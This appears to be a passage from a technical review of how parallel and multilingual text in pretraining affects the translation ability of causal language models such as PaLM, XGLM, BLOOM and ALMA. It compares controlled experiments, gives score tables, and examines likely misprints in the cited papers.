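| Korean | 8.8 million | 519,000 | 31.7 |
| Vietnamese | 8.6 million | 269,000 | 39.5 |
| Persian | 8.1 million | 80,000 | 39.3 |
| Serbian | 8.1 million | 49,000 | 46.5 |

PaLM translated from Serbian about as well as from Indonesian, despite having one fifteenth as many pairs for Serbian, and much better than from Korean. Other differences between the languages could easily hide any effect the pairs had. For example, Korean grammar is very unlike English grammar, and Serbian is related to Russian, for which PaLM had over 2 million pairs. The comparison therefore shows only that the pairs mattered less than such differences in a model of this size, and they may still have helped.

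### Prompts taken from the corpus

Briakou and colleagues also looked at how the translations were laid out, in case this led to better prompts. Most followed no regular pattern, but in some instances each sentence came directly before its translation, often with a short label and a colon. The researchers collected the most frequent labels and sorted them by hand.

The most common type of label was the English name of the language, such as "French:", with 1,464 cases. Researchers already used this format as their default prompt. Another 1,305 cases used the target language's word for "translation", such as "Traduction:", 981 used the language's name for itself, such as "Français:", and 568 used a code, such as "FR:". These counts are very small next to 28 million pairs, so PaLM can't have learned to translate mainly from labelled examples.

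The researchers then tried each type of label as a prompt for the full PaLM model. The table gives average chrF scores for translation from English into all 44 languages. A language detector checked whether each answer was in the requested language.

| Label in the prompt | Examples in the prompt | Answers in the right language | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English name ("French:") | 0 | 69.1% | 31.1 |
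| Code ("FR:") | 0 | 18.8% | 11.2 |
| Word for translation ("Traduction:") | 0 | 83.5% | 41.6 |
| Own name ("Français:") | 0 | 97.2% | 45.0 |
| English name ("French:") | 5 | 99.9% | 50.3 |
| Own name ("Français:") | 5 | 99.9% | 50.3 |

With the default prompt, almost a third of the answers were in the wrong language. Writing the target language's name in that language nearly eliminated the problem and raised the average score by about 14 points. For Arabic, the share of answers in the right language rose from 39% to 99%, and the score from 20.0 to 50.9. PaLM could therefore translate into Arabic much better than it did with the default prompt.

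The improvement did not depend on PaLM having seen the label beside translations. The search found no labels of any kind for Armenian or Kannada, but the change of prompt raised their scores by 19.5 and 13.7 points. A more likely reason is that the most probable continuation of a word in Armenian script is more Armenian. Indonesian was an exception. Its score fell from 58.9 to 27.3, and only 27% of the answers were in the right language.

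Serbian had the largest gain, from 3.3 to 55.3, although the detector had recognised nearly half of the original answers as Serbian. Serbian has two alphabets and the test sentences are in Cyrillic, so PaLM may have been writing correct Serbian in Latin letters, which would have matched almost none of the characters in the reference.

When translating into English, more than 99% of the answers were in English with the default prompt, and using the languages' own names in the prompt lowered the average slightly, from 33.0 to 31.3 BLEU. Wrong-language output therefore exaggerates the difference between the two directions when a test uses no examples.

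### Removing the translations

Briakou and colleagues trained new models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to separate the effect of translations from that of other non-English text. They left out computer code and all languages except English and the other 44, then sorted the remaining text into four groups. English made up 84.4% of it, monolingual text in other languages 14.1%, bilingual text without detected translations 1.0%, and text with translations 0.5%.

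At each size they trained one model on this full mixture and three on reduced versions:

1. Without translations, which they replaced with other bilingual text.
2. Without any bilingual text, which they replaced with monolingual text in the 44 languages.
3. Without any foreign text, which they replaced with English.

Every model trained on the same number of tokens, about 105 billion. The first two changes barely affect the amount of foreign text. If anything, the second increases it, because it replaces bilingual documents, which are partly in English, with documents that are not. A drop in quality after either change must therefore come from losing the bilingual text rather than from having less foreign text.

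The table shows average scores for French, German, Spanish and Italian, the four languages with the most text.

| Test | Parameters | Full mixture | No translations | No bilingual text | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, no examples (BLEU) | 1 billion | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Into English, no examples (BLEU) | 8 billion | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 17.3 |
| Into English, five examples (BLEU) | 1 billion | 14.8 | 8.9 | 6.1 | unclear |
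| Into English, five examples (BLEU) | 8 billion | 30.4 | 27.4 | 25.9 | unclear |
| Out of English, five examples (chrF) | 1 billion | 30.9 | 18.7 | 15.8 | 8.0 |
| Out of English, five examples (chrF) | 8 billion | 47.7 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 25.8 |

The two unclear entries probably result from a misprint. For translation into English with five examples, the paper prints the same scores for the English-only model as for the model without bilingual text, in all 44 languages and at both sizes. The scores probably belong to the model without bilingual text. If they were right for the larger English-only model, five examples would have raised its Ukrainian score from 1.0 to 23.7, but Briakou and colleagues write that this model could translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet. They nevertheless quote 25.9 as its average for the four largest languages, and that figure is best disregarded.

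Translations made up only 0.5% of the training text, but replacing them in the smaller model's training lowered its score for translating into English without examples by 7.4 points, more than half the total. Removing the rest of the bilingual text lowered the score by only another 1.2 points. Shao and colleagues later found a similarly large drop when they removed bilingual documents, in an experiment covered in the next section.

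Giving the smaller model examples in the prompt did not make up for removing translations from its training text. With five examples, the model trained without translations still scored 5.9 points lower when translating into English. When translating out of English, it scored 18.7 chrF, compared with 30.9 for the model trained with them. Briakou and colleagues consider a model with a score that low unable to translate in that direction.

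The tests of translation out of English without examples, which the table leaves out, show little about the effect of the training data. The smaller model scored between 15.1 and 16.4 chrF in the four largest languages whatever it had trained on, and the English-only version scored 15.1. It scored below 1 in Russian and Arabic. This is probably because the models mostly wrote English, which shares many short letter sequences with French or Italian but none with Russian. These tests used the default prompt, which often led even the full PaLM to write in the wrong language.

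### How the effect changed with size

Translations in the training data mattered much less to the larger model. With no examples in the prompt, removing these translations lowered its score for translating into English by 1.8 points, or 8%, compared with 59% for the smaller model. With five examples, the loss was 3.0 points, or 10%, compared with 40% for the smaller model.

The small loss without examples is hard to distinguish from chance. The larger model did slightly better with no bilingual text (22.4) than with bilingual text that had no translations (22.2). In Portuguese, which is outside the group of four, it scored 24.3 when trained on the full mixture, 29.6 without bilingual text and 24.6 with English only. Bilingual text can hardly have harmed the model that much, so individual scores in this test could easily be off by several points. Briakou and colleagues report one score per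 condition and no error bars.

The loss with five examples is more convincing, because removing translations lowered the larger model's scores for translating into English in all 15 languages that the study ranks as having high or medium amounts of text. Most of the remaining languages had scores too low to be informative.

With examples in the prompt, the larger model also benefited more from bilingual text that contained no detected translations. When it translated out of English, removing the translations lowered its score by 3.0 chrF, and removing the other bilingual text lowered it by another 4.0. The smaller model's score fell by 12.2 and then 2.9. Briakou and colleagues suggest that a larger model makes better use of weak signals, such as a French quotation in an English essay about the same subject. The other bilingual text must also have contained some undetected translations, including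 all those of single words and phrases.

It isn't clear how far this trend continues. Briakou and colleagues observe that the larger model was probably undertrained, because they gave both sizes the same amount of text. It had about 13 tokens per parameter, compared with about 105 for the smaller model. Using the same text helps isolate the effect of size, but a fully trained 8-billion-parameter model might behave differently. More training could help it learn the links between languages from monolingual text, which would make translations less important. But on the full mixture it would also see more translations, which could have the opposite effect.

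PaLM is more than 60 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter model and was trained on about seven times as much text, so results at two small sizes can't establish how much PaLM relied on its 28 million pairs. The effect of translations roughly halved with an eightfold increase in size, not the fourfold increase the paper reports, so it declines more gradually with size than the paper suggests. The paper leaves measuring a proper trend to later work.

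### Translating after training on English alone

The larger English-only model scored 17.3 BLEU when translating from the four largest languages into English without examples. The smaller one, trained on the same text, scored 1.1. The ability to translate must therefore have come from something in the English corpus that only the larger model could use.

One candidate is the language contamination that Blevins and Zettlemoyer measured, since Briakou and colleagues acknowledge that their filters made mistakes. For instance, their rules missed a four-word French quotation because it was too short. The other is the resemblance between languages, since English and French share many words, such as "nation" and "important".

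Briakou and colleagues report that the ability was limited to languages in the Latin alphabet, and the individual scores mostly agree.

| Language | Alphabet | English-only model into English, BLEU | Full-mixture model into English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Latin | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| French | Latin | 23.1 | 29.1 |
| German | Latin | 19.3 | 26.5 |
| Indonesian | Latin | 9.6 | 19.4 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 1.5 | 9.8 |
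| Russian | Cyrillic | 7.4 | 20.2 |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 1.0 | 18.4 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.6 | 8.5 |

Vietnamese and Russian don't fit the pattern. Vietnamese uses Latin letters but has few words in common with English, so its low score suggests that shared vocabulary matters more than a shared alphabet. Russian words look nothing like English ones, but the model probably learned Russian from text that the filters missed. Russian was one of the most common foreign languages in the corpus, so the filters would have missed more of it than of Ukrainian.

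Neither resemblance nor stray text helped much with translation out of English. With five examples, the larger English-only model scored 25.8 chrF in the four largest languages, and the model that had monolingual foreign text but no bilingual text scored 40.7. For the languages with a medium amount of text, the scores were 4.9 and 20.3. Monolingual text thus made a much larger difference than translations when the model translated into a foreign language, though there was about 30 times as much of it.

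This comparison lacks a model trained on only English and translations, because Briakou and colleagues always removed translations first and monolingual foreign text last. Training one would have shown how well a small amount of parallel text works when the model has little other text from which to learn the foreign language.

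## Two controlled experiments: foreign text with and without translations

Two groups have trained small causal models on corpora with nearly the same multilingual share but different amounts of parallel text. Shao and colleagues removed bilingual documents from ordinary web text. Qorib, Li and Ng added translated sentences to a mostly English corpus in *Just Go Parallel*. In both experiments, the models trained without parallel text translated much worse. This seems to contradict *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (Garcia and colleagues, 2023), in which a larger model translated very well after training on unpaired text.

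### Finding the bilingual documents

Shao and colleagues built three corpora, each with 60 billion tokens of English web text and 60 billion tokens of German, Spanish or French. They then looked for bilingual documents in two steps.

In the first step, a program split each document into sentences, and the fastText classifier gave every sentence one score for English and one for the other language. The program averaged the scores over the document, giving longer sentences more weight, and scaled the two averages to add up to 1. From these it calculated the document's entropy, which measures how mixed the languages are:

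H = −(P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂)

where P₁ is the English part and P₂ the other. H is 0 if the whole document is in one language and highest if the languages have equal parts. The program kept documents with an H above 0.1, which came to 5% of the corpus. If the logarithm is the natural one, a page that is 98% English and 2% French has an H of 0.098, so the threshold lies at about 2% foreign text.

In the second step, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 read these candidates. It rejected those that weren't really bilingual and sorted the rest.

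| | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual documents, share of corpus | 2.80% | 1.62% | 2.40% |
| Parallel, share of bilingual documents | 10% | 17% | 15% |
| Code-switching, share of bilingual documents | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Accidental mixtures, share of bilingual documents | 15% | 14% | 12% |

On average, 14% of the bilingual documents were parallel and 72% were code-switching, and parallel documents made up only about 0.3% of each corpus. Bilingual dictionaries and language-learning sites supplied about 15% of the French-English parallel documents, as did Airbnb and similar travel sites. Code-switching was a broad category that included forum threads in two languages, English articles with French quotations, and many pages from Pinterest.

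Because the method classifies whole documents, some translations remain in documents labeled monolingual or code-switching. A long English article that quotes and translates one French sentence could fall below the entropy threshold and count as monolingual. A forum thread in two languages could contain a few translated phrases and still count as code-switching.

### Translation without bilingual documents

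For each language pair, Shao and colleagues trained four models with 1.35 billion parameters. The first trained on the full corpus and the second on the corpus without bilingual documents. For the third, they put back only the parallel documents, and for the fourth, only the code-switching documents. All twelve models trained on 143 billion tokens, slightly more than one pass through the text. Each prompt contained five examples. The test sets differ between language pairs, so the BLEU scores below are comparable only within a row.

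| Direction | Full corpus | No bilingual documents | Parallel put back | Code-switching put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

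The paper gives the averages of the last three columns as 9.8, 20.2 and 12.4, but the rows average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8. The printed average for the full corpus, 22.3, is correct. With the recalculated averages, removing about 2% of the text lowered the models' BLEU score by 54%, and putting back the parallel documents recovered 91% of the loss.

The models lost about 12 points translating both into and out of English, whereas GPT-3 was weak in Romanian mainly when translating out of English. The models had plenty of text in each foreign language but lacked a way to match its words with English ones, which translation requires in both directions.

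Code-switching text restored between 3.4 and 7.7 points for Spanish and French, or 26% to 59% of the loss, but changed the German scores by only 0.4 points. Shao and colleagues' conclusion that it contributes very little is therefore true only for German. There were about five times as many code-switching documents as parallel ones, so each contributed far less than a parallel document. The undetected translations among the code-switching documents could explain some of the benefit. With only one model per condition, chance could explain some of the difference between German and the other two languages.

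Translation quality dropped partly because the models often answered in the wrong language. The researchers took 1,000 English-to-German translations from each model and had Llama identify their language. The model trained on the full corpus answered in German 86.6% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the model trained without bilingual documents. Putting back the parallel documents raised the rate to 89.7%, but putting back the code-switching documents raised it only to 45.2%. Most of the answers that weren't in German repeated the English sentence, even though the prompt included five English sentences with German translations.

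The answers that were in German were also worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU without bilingual documents in training and 17.4 with the full corpus. Either problem alone would have roughly halved the model's score. A caption in the paper gives 18.5 and 25.1 instead, which would mean a much smaller loss, but those figures are hard to reconcile with the overall scores of 5.0 and 16.2.

When Shao and colleagues read 100 of the German answers, they found that the model usually preserved who did what but dropped the details. It translated "The students should receive a grant immediately" without "immediately". In another sentence, it kept the statement that a decision was deliberate but left out the reason for it.

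A model may copy the source text before it learns to translate. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text in nine languages, with no parallel text except what the web pages happened to contain. They saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens and had each one translate single words, with five examples in the prompt. After 7 to 15 billion tokens, up to 56% of the answers were copies of the source word or of a word from the examples. After about 11 billion tokens, the model first translated words that shared no tokens with their translations. By the end of training, at about 37 billion tokens, it translated 32.1% of all the words correctly.

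Shared tokens helped the model early on but could also cause errors. When asked for the French equivalent of the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), it copied the first token, "irr", and continued in French to produce "irréparable". Shao and colleagues' model had trained on almost four times as much text but still repeated more than half of the English sentences, so it may have stopped partway through the change from copying to translating.

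### Why other abilities survived

Shao and colleagues measured matching rates at other depths as well as in the middle of the network, for which the rates were given earlier. A matching rate is how often a word or sentence was closest to its translation, based on 2,000 word pairs from a bilingual dictionary and 3,000 translated sentences.

| Position in the network | Words: full corpus | Words: no bilingual documents | Sentences: full corpus | Sentences: no bilingual documents |
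|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 40.7% | 19.7% | 60.6% | 55.9% |
| Halfway | 68.7% | 55.1% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Last layer | 25.5% | 18.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% |

Word matching declined more than sentence matching at every depth shown, which could explain why the models did about as well as before on most other tests. A model can often use the general meaning of two sentences to tell whether they contradict each other, but it has to find the right word to translate "kids".

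Two question-answering tests fit this explanation. In the first, the passage was in one language and the model had to answer in another. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 30.4% to 27.5% without bilingual documents. In the second, only the question was in a different language, so the model could copy its answer from the passage. Its score rose from 21.7% to 23.2% without bilingual documents.

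Scores on tests of reasoning and language understanding mostly changed by only a few points, but some of these tests could hardly have shown a loss because scores were already near chance. The German model trained on the full corpus answered 22.9% of four-choice science questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. It scored 51.9% at judging whether two sentences were paraphrases, which is also close to guessing.

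Another experiment supports the result for sentences. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish. Translated pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. To keep the subject matter similar, the researchers took 5% of every corpus from the same translation collections, whether or not the text was paired. The correlation between the representations of English sentences and those of their Finnish translations peaked at about 0.7 in all four models.

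Leino and Tiedemann did find signs that parallel text sped up the alignment early in training. They didn't test individual words or translation, so their result doesn't conflict with the large losses Shao and colleagues measured. They acknowledge that the web text may have contained translations, so even the model given 0% parallel text may have seen some.

### The same sentences, paired and unpaired

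Qorib, Li and Ng used far less foreign text. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on up to 167 billion tokens, most of them from SlimPajama, a large, mainly English collection. In the main conditions they added 54.1 million Indonesian-English sentence pairs and 33.9 million Chinese-English pairs. After processing, these came to 4.5 billion tokens, or 2.7% of the training text.

The researchers estimate that the rest of the corpus was 82.35% English, 0.19% Indonesian, 0.12% Chinese and 17.34% other languages. The figure for other languages is probably too high, because they ran the language classifier on single words, many of which exist in several languages. By their count, the corpus contained more Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, than Arabic or Japanese. If the estimates for Indonesian and Chinese are right, the rest of the corpus contained about 320 million Indonesian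 tokens and 200 million Chinese tokens. The added pairs contained roughly four times as much Indonesian and nine times as much Chinese.

Three models received the foreign sentences in different forms, always spread evenly through the corpus. The first received the sentences without their English translations. The second received the sentences and their translations, but with the English shuffled so that each foreign sentence appeared beside an unrelated English one. The third received each sentence beside its translation. The table gives BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt.

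| Added text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Foreign sentences alone | 2.49 | 9.75 | 1.73 | 4.25 |
| Foreign sentences beside unrelated English | 3.31 | 13.90 | 3.76 | 2.69 |
| Foreign sentences beside their translations | 31.80 | 33.66 | 23.21 | 12.51 |

The models in the last two rows trained on the same sentences for the same time and differed only in the pairing. The English-to-Indonesian score was 3.31 without pairing and 31.80 with it. Two corpora with the same multilingual share can therefore produce one model that can't translate and another that translates fairly well.

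The unpaired sentences raised the score for translating Indonesian into English from 0.97 to 13.90, but barely changed the score in the other direction. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed the same pattern.

The comparison may understate how much a model can learn from ordinary foreign text. The unpaired sentences were separated from their original documents, so the model had little context for learning what the words meant. BLOOM, an earlier multilingual model of similar size, had trained on 20 gigabytes of Indonesian and 261 gigabytes of Chinese, compared with less than 5 gigabytes of each here. It scored 21.92 from English to Indonesian and 18.10 from English to Chinese, far above the models trained on unpaired sentences but below the model trained with paired ones.

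Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a small model can learn to translate without side-by-side translations. The model they trained only on separate documents improved from an average of 2.03 BLEU after 20 billion tokens to 22.43 after 200 billion. But half of its training text was French, machine-translated from the English half, and few languages have web text like that.

Qorib and colleagues also examined the small number of translations already in SlimPajama. They searched the corpus for places where an Indonesian or Chinese word from the test sentences appeared within the same 2,048 tokens as its translation. The model trained without added pairs translated these words correctly more often than equally frequent words that never appeared near their translations. This is only a correlation, and the model translated very poorly overall, but the result fits Shao and colleagues'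 finding that bilingual documents mainly help a model match individual words.

The translation pairs didn't have to be of especially high quality. Qorib and colleagues used an automatic quality rating to discard over two thirds of the Indonesian pairs and about a quarter of the Chinese ones. With five examples in the prompt, the model trained on the remaining pairs scored slightly lower in all four directions than the model trained on all the pairs. Without examples, its score from English to Chinese was higher, at 24.20 compared with 9.62, but the other three scores differed by less than half a point.

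### When the translations appear in training

Qorib and colleagues tried placing the paired sentences at the start of training, throughout it, and at the end. These scores also use five examples.

| Position of the pairs | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.41 | 21.02 | 18.61 | 7.09 |
| Throughout | 31.80 | 33.66 | 23.21 | 12.51 |
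| End | 41.51 | 39.08 | 32.61 | 15.20 |

The researchers saved copies of each model during training and tested the one that did best on separate development data, so the scores in the first row come from an earlier copy, not the finished model. When the pairs came first, the model completely lost its ability to translate once they ran out and training continued on SlimPajama. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a network learned earlier.

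The model in the first row must therefore come from early in training, when it had been trained on little besides the sentence pairs. It averaged 36.5% on English common-sense tests, while the other models scored around 50%. This model resembles the one missing from the PaLM experiment, which would have been trained only on English and translations. About 4.5 billion tokens of sentence pairs, with almost no other text in either language, were evidently enough for a score of 25 from English to Indonesian.

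Whether a model forgets what it learned from translation pairs depends on what it trains on afterwards. In Qorib and colleagues' experiment, about 160 billion tokens of mostly English text followed the pairs. *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) instead followed them with monolingual text in the same foreign languages. It trained a finished English model with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion more tokens, a method described in the next section. Across ten Asian languages, the model averaged 19.00 when translating from English if the pairs came first, 22.69 if they came last, and 12.51 without any. The model therefore kept much of the benefit even when the pairs came first.

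Huang and colleagues found no such forgetting when they trained a model on joined English and French documents for 100 billion tokens and then on separate documents for 20 billion. That model averaged 34.03 BLEU, compared with 19.25 for a model trained only on separate documents and 22.34 for one trained on the joined documents last. They therefore recommend putting the joined documents first, the opposite of what Qorib and colleagues advise.

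The disagreement looks much smaller in their scores for the two prompt formats. The first format labelled sentences "English:" and "French:", and the second used "English phrase:" and "French phrase:". The table shows scores after 120 billion tokens of training, averaged over both translation directions and two test sets.

| Training | First prompt format, BLEU | Second prompt format, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
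| Separate documents only | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Joined documents only | 9.3 | 19.2 |
| Joined, then separate | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| Separate, then joined | 9.5 | 35.1 |

With the second format, putting joined documents last was slightly better, and the same was true in the comparisons at 80 and 180 billion tokens. The first format uses the same labels as the joined training documents, where a line break came directly after the label. The test treated a line break as the end of the answer, so the model may often have given an empty answer. Training on separate documents afterwards would have weakened this tendency, which would explain why that order worked with both formats.

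Part of the rise from 19 to 34 may also come from changes in the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, rather than from training in two stages. Huang and colleagues gradually lowered the rate during the second stage but kept it constant for the models trained by one method throughout. Lowering the rate near the end of training usually improves a model regardless of its data.

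### Training in one direction

In most conditions, Qorib and colleagues alternated which language came first in a pair. They also trained four models whose training ended with pairs in only one direction. The English-to-Indonesian model scored 44.32 in that direction, somewhat better than the model trained on all directions, which scored 41.51. Without examples, it scored 44.19, close to the 44.64 scored by NLLB, a slightly larger model that Meta built specifically for translation.

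These models could not translate in the direction they weren't trained on, and their output there was often nonsense. With five examples, the English-to-Indonesian model scored 0.14 from Indonesian to English. The Indonesian-to-English model scored 41.60 in the direction it was trained on and 0.04 in the other.

As in the Japanese-English experiment by Kondo, Utsuro and Nagata, a fixed order gives a causal model no practice in the opposite direction. The models did worse in that direction than one trained without any pairs, which scored 0.97 from Indonesian to English and 2.60 from English to Indonesian. Lack of practice alone should have left them about as good as that model, so the last stage of training must also have damaged the little ability they had. A masked model should be less vulnerable because it practises both directions on the same pair.

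### Unpaired text and a larger model

Garcia and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on unpaired text, using a mixture of training objectives that was 60% causal. Given five high-quality translations in the prompt, one model outperformed the best system in the 2021 WMT competition at translating news from English to Chinese. English and Chinese have different scripts and few words in common, so the model couldn't have relied on resemblances between words. The paper mainly reports scores from BLEURT, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings, which can't be compared with the BLEU scores above.

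The examples in the prompt don't explain why this model did so much better. Shao et al. and Qorib et al. also used five examples, but these did little for models trained without translations. For the model trained on foreign sentences beside unrelated English, they raised the English-to-Indonesian score only from 1.98 to 3.31. Garcia et al. found that the quality of the examples matters, but five good translations can't supply the vocabulary a model needs to translate a news article.

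Hidden translations are a more plausible explanation. "Unpaired" means that Garcia and colleagues didn't match sentences with their translations, and they don't report removing bilingual documents. Shao and colleagues' full corpus was unpaired in the same sense, yet the parallel documents it happened to contain accounted for about half of the models' BLEU score. If Garcia and colleagues' text contained a similar proportion of parallel documents, their result is compatible with both experiments.

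Model size probably matters too. Garcia and colleagues' trials of 1-billion-parameter models gave unsatisfactory results, and both of the other experiments used models of about that size. In Google's experiment with smaller versions of PaLM, removing translations did much less harm at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

A model's earlier training may have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues started with a model already trained on four trillion tokens, mostly English. When they replaced the foreign half of each pair with unrelated text, the average score fell from 31.12 to 22.03 out of English and from 38.04 to 23.19 into English. Pairing still helped, but this model translated much better without it than the one Qorib and colleagues trained from scratch.

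Garcia and colleagues also differed in using a mixture of training objectives, and none of these experiments tested whether the non-causal part improved translation. Separating the effects of size and hidden translations would require training a model with at least 8 billion parameters on a corpus without bilingual documents. The larger model in the PaLM experiment comes closest, but it was trained on only 105 billion tokens, fewer than Shao and colleagues used for a model one sixth its size.

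## XGLM and ALMA: giving a causal model more non-English text

Developers who want a causal model to translate more languages can include more text in those languages from the start of training, or add it after the model has trained mostly on English. Meta took the first approach with XGLM in 2021, and researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft took the second with ALMA in 2023. Neither project isolated the effect of the training text as cleanly as the controlled experiments did, but both used larger models than most of those experiments.

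### XGLM's training text

Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, describe XGLM, a family of four causal models with 564 million to 7.5 billion parameters. The models follow GPT-3's design but were trained on 30 languages from 16 language families. Of the 500 billion training tokens, 67.4% were non-English, compared with 7% of GPT-3's training text by word count.

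All the text came from Common Crawl, where English is far more common than most other languages. The collection from which Lin and colleagues drew XGLM's text had 803.5 billion English tokens, 147.8 billion Russian, 0.9 billion Swahili and 0.1 billion Burmese. They therefore upsampled the rarer languages, drawing text in them more often than it occurs in the collection. They used Lample and Conneau's rule with an α of 0.3 to choose sentences for the tokeniser. Applied to the token counts above, this rule would reduce the ratio of English to Swahili from 885 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

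Lin and colleagues upsampled several languages, including Korean, Finnish, Bulgarian and Hindi, more than they intended. They didn't measure the effect because training another model would have cost too much.

Their software also split each document at line breaks, identified the language of each paragraph, and grouped the paragraphs by language. A page with French paragraphs above their English versions would have become one French document and one English document. XGLM therefore probably trained on less parallel text than its large multilingual share suggests, although a translation on the same line as the original could have stayed with it.

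### XGLM and GPT-3 compared

Lin and colleagues compared the largest XGLM with the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, giving both the same 32 example translations in their prompts. They first tested translation between English and five other languages on WMT test sets. GPT-3 was slightly better into English, averaging 27.2 BLEU to XGLM's 26.8, but XGLM was better out of English, averaging 20.7 to GPT-3's 17.9. Its lead out of English came from Finnish, where it was 5.6 points ahead, and Russian, where it was 8.9 ahead. The models tied at 17.4 from English into Chinese.

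The second test used FLORES-101 and covered all 182 directions between 14 languages. XGLM scored higher than GPT-3 in 171 of them, and averaged 12.2 to GPT-3's 5.0. The scores are in spBLEU, a form of BLEU that splits text in every language with one shared tokeniser.

| Language | Into English: GPT-3 | Into English: XGLM | Out of English: GPT-3 | Out of English: XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.8 | 40.4 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
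| German | 40.4 | 38.8 | 25.9 | 27.6 |
| Catalan | 40.2 | 41.1 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| Russian | 28.1 | 30.4 | 11.2 | 24.2 |
| Bulgarian | 21.6 | 35.5 | 5.9 | 33.1 |
| Chinese | 21.1 | 20.7 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Korean | 8.3 | 19.9 | 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Swahili | 5.0 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 18.0 |
| Hindi | 1.2 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Burmese | 0.5 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 11.0 |

GPT-3 scored higher than XGLM in 11 translation directions. Seven of these were between English, French, German and Chinese. The other four were from Catalan or Korean into a third language, and both models scored below 10 on them. Lin and colleagues attribute GPT-3's higher scores to its training text, which covers some languages better than others, and to its strong English, which helps most when translating into English.

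The Catalan scores help explain GPT-3's trouble with Romanian. GPT-3 was trained on about 80 times as much German text as Catalan, but it translated both into English equally well. XGLM, which was trained on far more Catalan, scored only 0.9 points higher than GPT-3 from Catalan into English but 10.2 points higher from English into Catalan. This fits the suggestion that text in related languages, here French and Spanish, helps a model read a language more than it helps the model write it.

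Translation improved in both directions for languages with few relatives in GPT-3's training text. From Swahili into English, XGLM scored 31.6, slightly above the 30.4 of a 615-million-parameter system trained on parallel text. XGLM beat that system in 45 of the 182 directions, but its average score was lower, at 12.2 compared with 16.6.

The two models differ in more than their multilingual share. XGLM trained on 500 billion tokens and GPT-3 on about 300 billion, so XGLM had roughly 16 times as much non-English text but only 54% as much English. XGLM's tokeniser drew its 250,000 entries, about five times as many as GPT-3's, from text in all 30 languages. GPT-3 also trained on books and Wikipedia. Because of these differences, we can't tell how many points came from the larger share, but a better tokeniser alone could hardly have raised a Hindi score from 1.2 to 25.2.

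### BLOOM and wrong-language output

BLOOM, which the BigScience collaboration released in 2022, took the same approach at the scale of the largest GPT-3, with 176 billion parameters. It trained on text in 46 languages, of which 30% was English, 12.9% French and 0.7% Hindi. *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (Bawden and Yvon, 2023) compared BLOOM with OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English.

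BLOOM often failed to stop after translating a sentence. In one case it went on to repeat the sentence in Spanish, German and Italian. The extra text lowers BLEU, so Bawden and Yvon also scored the answers after removing everything after the first translation. The table gives these scores on WMT 2014 test sets.

| Direction | BLOOM, no examples | BLOOM, one example | OPT, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
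| French to English | 37.2 | 38.2 | 33.2 |
| English to French | 32.2 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Hindi to English | 24.3 | 25.0 | 0.6 |
| English to Hindi | 12.1 | 15.7 | 0.1 |

BLOOM outscored OPT by 5 points from French into English and by 14 points from English into French. As with XGLM and GPT-3 in Catalan, the additional text helped more with translating into the foreign language than out of it. BLOOM's size, nearly three times OPT's, must account for some of the difference, but it can't explain why OPT failed completely in Hindi.

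BLOOM also sometimes answered in the wrong language, mostly when translating out of English. Without an example in the prompt, 20% of the answers that should have been in Hindi were not, and neither were 6% of those that should have been in French. One example reduced these rates to 3% and 1.5%. When the target was English, fewer than 2% of answers were in the wrong language even without an example.

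Smaller versions of BLOOM were worse at translating between English and French in both directions, especially into French. With one example, the version with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 10.1 from English into French and 16.1 from French into English across seven prompt wordings. The full model averaged 32.6 and 34.9. The gap between the directions was therefore 6.0 points in the smaller model and 2.3 in the full model, although both were trained on the same text.

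### ALMA: adding languages to an English model

In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) built ALMA from Llama 2, a causal model from Meta. Meta reported that about 90% of Llama 2's pretraining text was in English. Xu and colleagues tested translation between English and each of German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, using WMT test sets from 2021 for Icelandic and 2022 for the rest. They scored the translations with BLEU and with COMET, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings, which agrees with human judges much better than BLEU does.

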